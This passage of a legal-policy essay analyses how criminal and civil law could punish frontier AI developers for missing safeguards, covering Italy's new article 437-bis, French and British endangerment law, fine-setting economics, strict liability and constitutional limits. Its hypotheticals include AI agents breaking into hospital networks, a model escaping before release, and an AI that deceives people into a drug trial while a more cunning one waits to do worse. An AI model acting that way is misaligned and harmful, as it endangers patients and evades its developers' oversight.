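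According to NT+ Diritto, omitting the measures carries one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the omission endangers the security of the State. Tampering carries two to six years, or three to ten if State security is endangered. The June draft also applied the higher range to danger to public safety. If NT+ Diritto's summary is exact, the final text sets the same range for endangering a whole city as for endangering one patient, which is odd for a technology whose worst accidents could affect thousands of people. The draft reduced sentences for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third, so the ordinary five-year maximum would still be four years and two months after the smallest reduction.

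A company is liable under a new article, 25-vicies, of Italy's 2001 decree on corporate liability. The draft set the fine at 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. A court could also suspend the company's licences or ban it from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, but the government deliberately left out a complete ban on doing business. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that saving money on safety checks or getting a product to market sooner can satisfy the decree's requirement that the crime be in the company's interest or to its advantage. A frontier developer that skips a test to beat a competitor would plainly meet that requirement.

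### Systems, but not models

Article 437-bis applies only to high-risk systems, as defined in article 6 of the EU's AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in an annex, such as critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, policing or border control, unless it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights.

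Frontier models fall under a different part of the AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is a component used to build a system, and it does not become high-risk simply because it is powerful. Law 132 also distinguishes systems from models. Its first article, in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), sets out principles for both, but the new crime mentions only systems.

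The offence therefore does not cover frontier models as such. Software that sorts job applications can be a high-risk system, as Rinaldini points out, even though it is hard to imagine it killing anyone. A model is not high-risk merely because it could explain how to make a nerve agent. In the hospital example, the offence would cover an AI system that the hospital used to decide which emergency patients to treat first, but probably not the agent that broke into the hospital's computers.

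A frontier developer could still be liable if it designed or sold a high-risk system of its own, for example an AI controller for a city's water supply. Its liability is less clear if another company builds the controller on its general-purpose model. Article 437-bis mentions training, so a prosecutor might argue that the developer had trained the system. But the AI Act generally treats a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as the new provider, with the provider's duties. The company that built the controller would therefore be a more natural target than the developer.

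The category may also change without a decision by the Italian Parliament. Tufarelli and La Porta (2026) describe the Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, two months before the Italian offence took effect. The European Commission had proposed it partly to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, in some cases by more than a year. A developer charged before a postponed duty takes effect would presumably argue that no safety measure was yet required. A criminal offence that borrows its definitions from another law should at least specify which version of that law applies.

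A drafter could extend an article like 437-bis to frontier developers by covering models with systemic risk as well as high-risk systems. But the offence would still not specify which safeguards those developers needed.

### The complaint that the offence is vague

Michelin quotes an unnamed source who is following the decree as saying that in Italy "criminal law is everywhere". The technology industry mainly complains that the EU wrote the AI Act to give companies one set of rules, and Italy has added a second. Michelin's sources expect this to make the law harder to predict and compliance more expensive. They also mention the recent final conviction of Mauro Moretti, the former head of Italy's state railways, over the Viareggio fire. The case did not involve AI, but it reminded foreign executives that Italian courts may hold them personally responsible for safety failures.

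Industry would probably object to any new crime, and anonymous complaints are weak evidence that companies will leave. Vagueness is a more serious objection. A factory manager who is required to put a guard over a blade knows what to fit. But "technical safety measures" against malfunction could include filters on a model's answers, limits on what an agent can do, extra training, or all of these. Once a system has malfunctioned, people may also be too quick to conclude that its safeguards were inadequate.

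Rinaldini approves of the offence on the whole, but she too worries that if courts interpret gross negligence broadly, they could convict companies simply because something went wrong. This would conflict with the Italian principle that criminal responsibility is personal. She points out that even the most diligent company may struggle to predict the effects of a complex AI system when technical standards change so quickly.

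The government responds in its explanatory papers that the offence covers only high-risk systems and only omissions that create a real danger, so most breaches of the AI Act will not be crimes. These limits narrow the offence, but a company that wants to avoid endangering anyone still has to guess which measures a court will later consider necessary. Critics of the draft also asked for better protection for companies that comply with the AI Act. Rinaldini expects the Act's duties to help courts judge a company's precautions, but that would give companies much less certainty than a rule that compliance is enough.

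The main change to the offence that Rinaldini reports between June and August is a separate rule, in the final version, for professional users of high-risk systems who intentionally fail to provide human oversight. This seems fair to a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, because the hospital can assign a doctor to check the results but cannot redesign the software. The rule does not reduce the developer's uncertainty about technical safeguards.

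The better remedy is the one proposed for a homicide offence, which is for the state to set the safeguards or a regulator to approve them. Endangerment offences need precise duties as much as a homicide offence does, and perhaps more, because prosecutors can use them far more often.

### Presuming causation in a civil claim

Decree 160 also helps victims who sue. Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains that an injured person can ask the judge to order the company to disclose technical documents, including those on how it managed risks and supervised the system. If the company disobeys, the judge can take that into account when deciding whether the victim's allegations are true. Victims can also sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the company's insurer.

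The court then presumes that the violation caused the damage. If an AI system tells a hospital that a patient can safely wait, and the patient dies, the family still has to prove that the company violated its duty and that they suffered a loss, but they don't have to prove what the system would have done if the company had complied. The company presumably has to show that the patient would have died anyway, for example by running the corrected system on the same patient's records.

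Presuming causation will sometimes make a company pay for harm it did not cause. In the earlier example, where the breach caused only three of every five fatal attacks, all five companies would pay if none could rebut the presumption. That is tolerable in a civil court but not in a homicide trial. In a civil case someone must bear the loss, and the company broke the rule, knows the system and has insurance.

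Italy presumes causation where only money is at stake and does not require it for the new crime, which can carry a prison sentence. Prosecutors can still charge negligent homicide under article 589 after a death, but they cannot rely on the presumption in that case.

### France and a deliberate breach

France has had a general endangerment offence since the 1990s. Article 223-1 of its Penal Code makes it a crime to expose someone directly to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability through the same kind of manifestly deliberate breach that raises the French penalty for causing a death. The offence does not require a death and carries a maximum prison sentence of one year.

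French courts require proof of danger beyond the breach itself. The Court of Cassation has held that driving at extreme speed is not enough without other circumstances that put people at immediate risk, such as heavy traffic. The risk must be immediate, but the harm can come much later. Courts have convicted companies that exposed workers to asbestos dust, although cancer may take decades to appear, because the exposure was immediate.

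The asbestos cases are encouraging for an AI offence, since a dangerous model might also do its harm long after the breach. The word "directly" is more of a problem. Asbestos fibres go from the building site into a worker's lungs, but a missing safeguard against poisons endangers people only if a user asks for instructions and then decides to use them. A French court might well find that this exposure was not direct. A broken promise in a company's own safety framework would probably not count as the required breach, as with the higher penalty for causing a death.

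### Britain and the possibility of danger

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is much broader. Section 3 requires an employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its business does not expose members of the public to risks to their health or safety. Breaching this duty is a crime, and the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's air-conditioning system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had escaped into the air where passers-by could inhale them. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the Act refers to "risks", and a risk is the possibility of danger. The prosecution therefore did not need to prove that any member of the public had actually been in danger. Under article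 437-bis, an Italian prosecutor would have to prove considerably more than the possibility of danger.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a farm when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil, and nobody could say exactly why. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove there was a risk, but did not have to identify what the company should have done differently. The accident itself was good evidence of a risk. The company then had to show that it had taken all reasonably practicable precautions. The Lords added that the Act covers only risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones.

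The Court of Appeal had applied a similar limit that year in *R v Porter*. A three-year-old boy jumped from steps in a school playground, injured his head and later died after catching an infection in hospital. The court quashed the headmaster's conviction because the risk had to be real, not hypothetical, and the steps were not unusually dangerous.

As worded, section 3 seems to cover an AI company that runs its business in Britain. An inspector could argue that the company allowed a hazard to exist by having an agent able to break into hospital computers, whether or not the hazard reached anyone, as with the bacteria in the museum's air-conditioning. The company would answer that the danger is speculative, like the one in *Porter*. The section also shares a weakness with Slabe's proposed offence, because the company might not learn until its trial which precautions were reasonable. That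 uncertainty seems acceptable for an ordinary safety offence but not for manslaughter.

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted for amendments to criminalise unsafe chatbots, but these cannot become law unless the Commons agrees. An offence aimed at chatbots would be easier to apply to a general-purpose chatbot than Italy's, because it would not matter what people used the chatbot for or whether it counted as a high-risk system. But it could easily miss an agent that works without talking to anyone, or a model that escapes before its developer puts it into a product. "Unsafe" would also need a careful definition, since almost any chatbot will eventually give some user harmful advice.

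### Proving that a model is dangerous

An endangerment offence avoids several problems that would defeat a manslaughter charge. Ceon Broughton's conviction was overturned because his girlfriend had a 10 per cent chance of dying even with medical help. Under an endangerment offence, it would be enough that leaving her without help exposed her to a much greater risk. A user's free choice to kill also matters less than it does under *Kennedy*, because the risk that someone will make that choice is part of the danger, at least if the statute has no word like "directly".

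However, proving danger also requires estimating risk, which for AI may be harder than estimating causation. Suppose ten people a year ask a chatbot for help with poisoning someone. With the required safeguard, the chatbot helps one of them, and without it the chatbot helps nine. If one in 50 of the people it helps goes on to kill, the missing safeguard raises expected deaths from 0.02 to 0.18 a year. If one in 5,000 does, it raises them from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

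| | One helped user in 50 kills | One helped user in 5,000 kills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year with the safeguard | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Expected deaths a year without it | 0.18 | 0.0018 |
| Added deaths a year | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| Probability of causation if someone dies | 89% | 89% |

The danger differs by a factor of a hundred, but the probability of causation is the same because it depends only on how much the breach multiplies the risk, so the proportion of users who go on to kill cancels out. Engineers can measure how often the model helps, but nobody knows how many of the people it helps would commit murder. A prosecutor needs at least a rough estimate of that number to prove danger, but may not need it to prove causation.

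The two tests can therefore catch different companies. If a breach raises the chance of a fatal attack from 0.001 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a death that follows is 99 per cent likely to be due to the breach. But a court might reasonably doubt that a one-in-a-thousand chance, assessed as of the time before release, was a concrete danger. If a breach raises the chance from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent, the added risk is almost the same, but a death that follows is only about 5 per cent likely to be due to the breach. The second company might look more dangerous to a jury because its total risk is higher, even though nearly all of that risk would have been lawful. A statute should specify that only the danger added by the breach counts.

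The phrase "danger to life" also gives a court no guidance on how to take the number of lives at risk into account. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person may not be a concrete danger, but the same chance of killing ten thousand people should surely be treated differently.

Prosecutors will find the danger easiest to prove after a near miss. If an agent enters a hospital's network and an engineer stops it minutes before it shuts down the ventilators, a jury will not need probability estimates to see the danger. But many alarming incidents will not endanger anyone's life. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face put a particular person in danger of death, however worrying it was as a sign of what agents might do next.

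An abstract-danger offence avoids this problem. The legislature or a regulator, with expert advice, decides once that nobody may release a model above a certain capability without a certain safeguard. The prosecution then has to prove only the release and the missing safeguard. But the rule will sometimes punish a company whose release was harmless, perhaps because another safeguard gave the same protection. If the penalty is serious, the company should be allowed to prove that its release was harmless. It is fair to put that burden on the company because it has the model and the test results.

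This approach suits the control duties on the shortlist because each is meant to prevent a specific danger. It should not extend to late reports and missing publications, which do not usually endanger life. A concrete-danger offence remains useful for hazards that no specific rule yet covers, although prosecutions will succeed only in fairly clear cases.

### When people have died

An endangerment conviction may seem inadequate after a death. In October 2000 a cracked rail broke apart at Hatfield, north of London, derailing a train and killing four people. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against Balfour Beatty, the company that maintained the track, and the company pleaded guilty to breaching the Health and Safety at Work Act. That offence was exposing people to a risk, and the company would have been guilty of it even if no one had been hurt.

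A conviction for having "exposed persons to risk" does not mention that anyone died. Someone who thinks the deaths were a matter of luck will see nothing wrong with that, but a conviction is also a public statement about what happened, and for the families of the dead, this one leaves out the most important part. French families made a similar complaint about the word "involuntary" when they asked for an offence of road homicide.

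Article 437 of Italy's Criminal Code, immediately before the new AI article, is a better model. It punishes anyone who intentionally removes or fails to install equipment meant to prevent workplace accidents. The factory manager who took the guard off the cutting machine would commit this offence even if no worker touched the blades. If an accident or disaster results, the sentence rises to between three and ten years. Article 437-bis also punishes a missing safeguard, but its penalties rise according to the kind of danger, not whether anyone dies.

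For a frontier developer, the basic offence could be a knowing breach of one of the shortlisted control duties, without proof that the release endangered anyone. Inspectors could use it before anyone died. If someone died and the prosecution proved that the breach caused the death, the company would be convicted of causing it. If the prosecution could not prove causation, as in Broughton's appeal, the company would still be guilty of the basic offence.

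## Setting a proportionate penalty when the harm was a matter of chance

Suppose two companies release similar AI models, and each knowingly leaves out a safeguard that the law requires. An agent running on the first company's model shuts down a hospital's computers, and several patients die. Prosecutors can prove that the safeguard would have saved them. The second company's model harms nobody, and an inspector discovers a year later that the safeguard is missing. Under a two-tier offence, the first company receives the higher penalty and the second only the basic one, although both made the same decision with the same information.

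The American criminal lawyer Schulhofer argued in *Harm and Punishment* (1974) that the law can seldom justify punishing one company more than another when both skipped the same safeguard and only one caused a death. The threat of punishment works, if at all, when a company is deciding whether to skip the safeguard, and at that point neither company knows whether anyone will die. The two are also equally to blame, so if the basic penalty is right for the company that caused no death, the higher penalty is too severe for the other. Schulhofer also pointed out that grading crimes by their results can punish the less blameworthy offender more. Under the Model Penal Code, negligently causing a death is a felony, while recklessly endangering someone is only a misdemeanour, even if that person is seriously injured.

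One reply is that a death is evidence of how dangerous the conduct was. Schulhofer accepted that people who cause harm have, on average, taken bigger risks, but thought the average was a poor guide to how much risk a particular person took. In a study of shootings in Chicago, 68 per cent of attacks that caused multiple wounds to the head or chest with a .38 calibre gun were fatal, compared with 17 per cent of those that caused a single .22 calibre wound to the abdomen, back or neck. Yet most of the deaths came from less dangerous attacks, because those were much more common. AI disasters could easily follow the same pattern. If 90 careless companies each add a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster and ten reckless ones each add 0.5 per cent, nearly two-thirds of the added disasters will come from the careless companies. At most, Schulhofer would let a death create a rebuttable presumption that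 the conduct was extremely dangerous.

Nearly every Western legal system still lets results affect punishment. In *Foreword*, Kadish calls this the "harm doctrine" and considers it rationally unsupportable, though he concedes that it matches the intuitions of lawyers and the public. The philosopher David Lewis gives a better reason for it than intuition in a footnote to *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Someone who shoots and kills violates the victim's right not to be harmed as well as the right not to be endangered, while someone who shoots and misses violates only the second. In the same way, both developers endangered hospital patients, but only one killed any. Lewis did not think this settled the matter, because the two gunmen did the same thing. Still, the argument seems a good reason to name the deaths in the conviction and increase the sentence, though it doesn't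 show by how much.

### Lewis's lottery

In his own defence of the harm doctrine, Lewis imagines a country that punishes every attempted murder, successful or not, with a lottery. A gunman who exposed his victim to an 80 per cent risk of death draws from a bundle of eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. Everyone who commits the same crime faces the same odds. Armies once punished mutiny by lottery too, executing one soldier in ten.

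Lewis then changes the lottery step by step. An official could draw the straws before the trial and announce the result afterwards. The official could also replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, in which the gunman loses if the stand-in victim dies. This works because it exposes him to exactly the risk he imposed. Finally, the crime can serve as its own re-enactment. If the victim lives, the gunman gets a short prison sentence, and if the victim dies, the gunman is executed. The law already treats attempted murder and murder this way where there is a death penalty. Lewis concludes that if an open lottery would be just, existing practice is just too.

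But Lewis wasn't sure that an open lottery would be just. Its defender can say that courts never try to make equally guilty people suffer equally, since one prisoner may fall ill and another may not: "What we equalize is our contribution to expected suffering." Lewis thought the defender was winning the argument but was probably wrong. He suspected that the practice was unjust, though he admitted that he could not explain why.

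A two-tier offence is a lottery of this kind. Every convicted company pays the basic penalty, and a company whose breach kills someone pays more. Lewis's defence works only if a company's chance of receiving the higher penalty matches the risk it wrongly created. If courts imposed that penalty after any disaster that followed a breach, they would also punish companies for disasters that would have happened anyway, and the chance of the higher penalty would exceed the risk created. Requiring prosecutors to prove that the breach caused the death corrects this. Companies must also be able to pay the higher penalty. A small developer with few assets cannot pay several billion dollars, so it stands to lose much less than a rich competitor that created the same risk.

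### Putting a price on the risk

Economists have a formula for the size of the penalty. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) started the modern economic study of law enforcement, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set out the theory that grew from it. If the state catches every offender, the best fine equals the harm. Where the harm is uncertain, the fine should equal the expected harm, which is the added probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the state catches only some offenders, the fine must rise to make up for those who escape:

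fine = expected harm ÷ probability of being caught

Suppose a missing safeguard adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000, or one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated annually) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

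The fine should therefore be $14.2 million if inspectors find every breach, $28.4 million if they find half, and $142 million if they find one in ten. California's current maximum of $1 million would cover about 7 per cent of the expected harm even if inspectors found every breach.

A legislature could instead punish only the breaches that lead to disaster. Since one breach in 1,000 does so, the penalty would have to be 1,000 times as large as a penalty for every breach to deter the company equally.

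| | Fine for every breach | Penalty only after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| How often a company in breach pays | Every time | Once in 1,000 breaches |
| Penalty needed | $14.2 million | $14.2 billion |
| Expected penalty if the company can pay in full | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| Expected penalty if the company has only $1 billion | $14.2 million | $1 million |

The largest technology companies could pay a $14.2 billion penalty, but a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold would need more than 28 years of revenue to pay it. As the last row of the table shows, a company with $1 billion can lose at most that amount in a disaster, so its expected penalty is only $1 million. It would save money by skipping a $5 million safeguard, even though that safeguard is worth $14.2 million to everyone else. For a disaster that killed a million people, the penalty would be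 $14.2 trillion, which no company could pay.

Punishing a breach only after a disaster can also punish too much. Suppose a lawful release already carries a 0.2 per cent chance of the same disaster and the breach raises it to 0.3 per cent. The breach still adds one expected death. But if courts impose $14.2 billion after every disaster that follows a breach, the expected penalty is 0.003 × $14.2 billion, or $42.6 million. That is three times the expected harm, because two of every three such disasters would have happened anyway. Multiplying the penalty by the probability of causation, here one-third, would make the expected penalty equal the expected harm, but a criminal court cannot partly convict a company of homicide. If the court instead requires proof that the breach caused the disaster, figures like these will never be enough, and the expected penalty may fall to nothing. A fine for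 every breach avoids both errors because it depends only on the added risk.

Shavell reached a similar view in more general terms in his 1984 article comparing liability with safety regulation. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, which favours making them pay for the harm they cause. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Both arguments apply to frontier AI, because the companies know the most about the danger but could not pay for the worst of it.

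Under the economic formula, a company that would earn $50 million by releasing its model early will pay the $14.2 million fine and release it, a result that criminal lawyers dislike. Polinsky and Shavell count this as the best outcome because the gain exceeds the harm, though they note that some writers would not count gains from harmful acts at all. No payment should entitle a company to knowingly break a rule that protects life, so the court should add the company's profit from the breach to the fine.

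A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether a missing safeguard adds a 0.1 or a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster, and that difference changes the fine tenfold. Drafters therefore need a method of setting fines that works with rough estimates.

### How English judges grade a risk

English judges already fine companies for creating risks that harmed no one. They follow the Sentencing Council's guideline for offences under the Health and Safety at Work Act, which applies in England and Wales. The judge first places the company's blameworthiness at one of four levels, the highest of which covers deliberate breaches. The judge then chooses a harm category based on how serious the risked harm was and how likely it was to happen. The guideline's figures for a large company that deliberately exposed someone to a risk of death are as follows.

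| Likelihood of the harm | Harm category | Starting point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | £4 million | £2.6 million to £10 million |
| Medium | 2 | £2 million | £1 million to £5.25 million |
| Low | 3 | £1 million | £500,000 to £2.7 million |

The fine can also rise if the breach exposed several people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm, meaning more than a trivial cause. In either case, the judge must consider moving up a category or well up within the range.

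The guideline gives no percentages, but if a 0.1 per cent chance counts as low, both developers would begin in category 3. Because each endangered many people, a judge might move both to category 2, where the starting point is £2 million. The patients' deaths might then take the unlucky company's fine towards the top of that range, which is £5.25 million. Bad luck would roughly double or triple its fine, whereas the penalty imposed only after a disaster was 1,000 times the fine for the breach. This seems about right, because the deaths count but most of the punishment is for what the company chose to do.

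The guideline has too few steps for AI. Going from a high likelihood of harm to a low one cuts the starting point by only three-quarters, although the probability may be 100 or more times lower. Exposing ten thousand people to a risk may raise the fine no more than exposing ten. This hardly matters in a factory, where an accident seldom kills more than a few people, but an AI guideline would need extra categories for risks to hundreds, thousands and millions of people.

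The likelihood of harm could also be hard to prove. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, reports that in the *Faltec* case the Court of Appeal required judges to apply the criminal standard of proof to the risk of harm, and not to substitute an impression for evidence. The British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* describes a case against the brewer Carlsberg in which the choice of harm category changed the starting point for the fine by more than £1 million. The court chose category 1 and fined the company £3 million. Experts might disagree so widely about the risk from an AI model that a judge could be sure only of the lowest category.

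The agency that sets the safeguards could avoid this by assigning each one to a risk category in advance. It might, for example, put safeguards against biological weapons in a higher category than safeguards against fraud. The court would then only have to decide which safeguard was missing. The company should be able to argue for a lower category if it had other protection in place.

The amounts would also have to suit much bigger companies. The guideline's tables class a company as large once its turnover reaches £50 million, and frontier developers have far higher turnovers. Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs* (2025) mentions that Tesco, a supermarket chain with a turnover of £50 billion, paid £7.5 million for placing unsafe food on the market. That was 0.015 per cent of its turnover. Since June 2025, judges have had firmer instructions to consider fines above the normal range for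 very large organisations. According to the Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments*, they cannot just scale up the figures in the table, but the fine must be large enough to make managers and shareholders see the need to comply. The Health and Safety Lawyers' Association objected during the consultation that this could give the company's size too much weight relative to the seriousness of the offence. The Council responded by adding a reference to seriousness.

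The expected harm of a missing safeguard should set the minimum fine, because it is the same whoever omits the safeguard. A developer's wealth is a good reason to go above that minimum, since a fine that worries a small developer may be a minor expense to a large one, but limited means are not a good reason to go below it. Under the guideline, a fine may put a company out of business if the case is bad enough, and it should never be cheaper to offend than to take precautions.

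### SB 1047 and the cost of training

SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, instead tied the maximum civil penalty for certain violations to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. If the computing power had cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

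The bill's penalty applied to any violation that caused a death, an injury, damage to property or a theft, and to any violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if nobody was hurt. Some people believed it applied only after the disasters that the bill's main duties concerned, which were those with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer whose violation posed an imminent threat faced the same maximum penalty whether or not anyone happened to be hurt.

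Training cost is better suited to capping a fine than to setting one. Accountants can calculate it, and a company that spends more on training can usually pay more. But it is a poor measure of danger. An expensive model with one minor safeguard missing could attract a larger penalty than a cheap model that helps people make nerve agents. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

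### Damages instead of punishment

Civil courts could also make developers pay for the risks they take. *Your AI Breaks It?*, an article by the American law professor Weil, proposes holding frontier developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use explosives or keep tigers. Since a company cannot pay for a million deaths, Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has deceived people in a way that neither its maker nor its user intended, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do much worse. The court would make the company pay for both the side effects and the larger risk.

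The method's success depends on how often such warnings occur. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, but only ten times the maximum if there are ten. By his reasoning, covering the $14.2 billion disaster would take about 15 warnings per catastrophe if the company can pay $1 billion at a time. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, the method deters nobody. Weil accepts this and suggests that regulators might then have to approve models before release.

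A court would also have to estimate how large the catastrophe would have been, and somebody would have to sue, which Hugging Face chose not to do. Criminal prosecution has a clear advantage here, because a public prosecutor can charge the breach behind a near miss without waiting for a victim to sue.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill under which a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Each frontier developer involved in making the model would be liable for the whole amount, and a company that releases a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable disasters for five years.

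Strict liability has one technical advantage over a manslaughter penalty, which is that it can charge a company exactly the expected harm of a breach without a court having to decide which disasters the safeguard would have prevented. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.2 per cent with the safeguard and 0.3 per cent without it. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $28.4 million for disasters if it complies and $42.6 million if it doesn't, and the $14.2 million difference equals the expected harm of the breach. This works only because careful companies pay too, which is a fair way to allocate losses but would be indefensible as a punishment for homicide.

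The bill does not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that damages give a company no reason to avoid harms larger than everything it owns, and that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous. If they had to choose, they would prefer safety regulation, supplemented by civil claims. Making several developers liable together helps only if one of them is rich enough to pay. The threshold also means that a disaster that kills 99 people might fall outside the new rule, although victims could still bring ordinary claims.

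Strict civil liability and criminal fines can operate together. Liability would compensate victims and charge companies for the danger that remains even when they obey the law, while fines would penalize the extra danger from a breach. Together they can create incentives for safety without a homicide conviction, so the case for a conviction has to rest on blame.

### Legal limits on the penalty

The Excessive Fines Clause in the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. The Supreme Court first struck down a penalty under it in *United States v Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was his, and he could lawfully take it abroad, so the only harm was that the government would not have known it had left. The court refused to let the government keep all of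 it. A developer could likewise argue that a $14.2 million state fine was excessive for a late report that concealed no danger. The argument would be much weaker if the company had left out a safeguard against mass killing, even if nobody died. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause protects companies, but Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does.

Juries may also have to decide the facts that determine a large fine. In *Southern Union v United States* (2012), a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, and the maximum fine depended on how many days it had done so. The Supreme Court held that a jury had to find any fact that raised the maximum. If an AI statute set the maximum at the expected harm, prosecutors would have to prove the probability of a disaster beyond reasonable doubt, which they could almost never do. This is another reason to assign each safeguard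 to a risk category in advance, because a jury can decide whether a particular safeguard was missing.

The Excessive Fines Clause does not limit the punitive damages Weil proposes, which are awarded in private lawsuits, but the constitutional guarantee of due process does. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. Courts may consider harm that could have happened, but the Court said in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) that this means potential harm to the person suing. Weil would make a company pay for the risk to millions of other people. A fine payable to the state avoids this problem, because the state can punish on behalf of everyone put at risk.

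Article 49(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "the severity of penalties must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence". The Charter binds member states when they implement EU law, so it would probably apply to a national offence based on breaches of the AI Act. *Maksimovic*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, suggests what might be disproportionate, although the court relied on the freedom to provide services rather than the Charter. Austria had fined managers for missing paperwork about foreign workers, with a high minimum fine for each worker and no limit on the total. The court held that this was disproportionate. A fine for a missing AI safety report, multiplied by the number of users, would look similar.

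A company may also face several legal proceedings over one breach. The European Commission could fine it under the AI Act, a national court could convict it over the deaths, and the families could sue. Article 50 of the Charter forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The families' claims do not raise this problem, because compensation is not punishment. Combining a Commission fine with a criminal penalty might, because the Court of Justice considers a penalty's severity as well as its official name. In *Menci* (2018), however, the Court allowed Italy to prosecute a man who had already paid a heavy tax penalty for the same unpaid VAT, provided that the two proceedings served complementary aims and the total punishment was no more than necessary.

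American law is more permissive, since a legislature may authorise two punishments for the same conduct if the court imposes them in one trial. Each state may also punish separately, so a developer could in principle pay fines to California, New York and Illinois for the same release. A two-tier offence also raises the question of what happens if someone dies after the company has paid the basic fine. In *Diaz v United States* (1912), the Supreme Court allowed a homicide trial after an assault conviction because the victim was still alive at the first trial.

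Whatever the constitution permits, the court that sentences last should deduct the earlier fines. English judges already have to check that the total sentence for several offences is just and proportionate. Deducting the fines also makes economic sense, because if the basic fine already covers the expected harm, a second penalty of $14.2 billion after a disaster makes the company pay twice for the same risk. Any extra penalty for a death should therefore be modest and should serve to acknowledge the wrong done to the victims.

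### Whether more deaths should mean more punishment

The Paris appeal court's fines over the Flight 447 crash came to less than €1,000 per death for each company. Many people would find that insulting. It seems to follow that the penalty should grow with each death, since each victim had a separate right to life.

But the number of deaths is often as much a matter of luck as whether anyone dies. An agent might shut down a hospital on a night when two patients are on ventilators, or on a night when twenty are. The company that left out the safeguard did not choose which, and a penalty ten times as high on the second night would repeat, on a larger scale, the unfairness that Schulhofer complained of. Prison sentences also cannot keep growing in proportion to the number of deaths. Italy caps them at 15 years for negligent homicide, however many people die. A fine cannot take more than the company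 has, so beyond that point further deaths add nothing to the penalty.

The number of people whom the breach put at risk is a better measure, because the company could have estimated it before the release. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing ten people has an expected harm of 0.01 deaths, or $142,000 at the official value. The same chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected harm of one death, or $14.2 million. The basic fine should rise with the expected harm, whether or not anyone dies.

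If people die after the company learns of the danger, each death that prosecutors can prove should increase the penalty, up to a limit in the statute. These deaths are no longer bad luck, since the company could have prevented them by acting on what it knew. And if the penalty were the same for one death as for a thousand, a company whose model had just killed someone would have less reason to withdraw it while others were still at risk. For deaths before any warning, one increase of about the size that English judges use would be enough, however many people died.

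## Deciding whether to charge the company, its executives or its engineers

A court can fine a company only if the law can treat what people did as the company's crime. This is easy when a workshop's owner removes a machine's guard himself, but harder at a frontier developer, where a release passes through many teams. Suppose an engineer notices that the required safeguard test never ran and records this in a log. A product manager schedules the release without reading the log. The chief executive approves it because the safety checks are marked complete in a summary. An agent running on the model then shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

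### Four ways for a company to be guilty

Until recently, an English company was usually guilty of a serious crime only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In practice this meant a board member, according to the law firm briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (Slaughter and May, 2026). In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter trial of its operator, P&O, collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the crime against anyone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind. The rule favoured large companies, whose directors are furthest from the work. The developer in the example would also escape conviction under this rule, because its chief executive knew nothing about the missing test.

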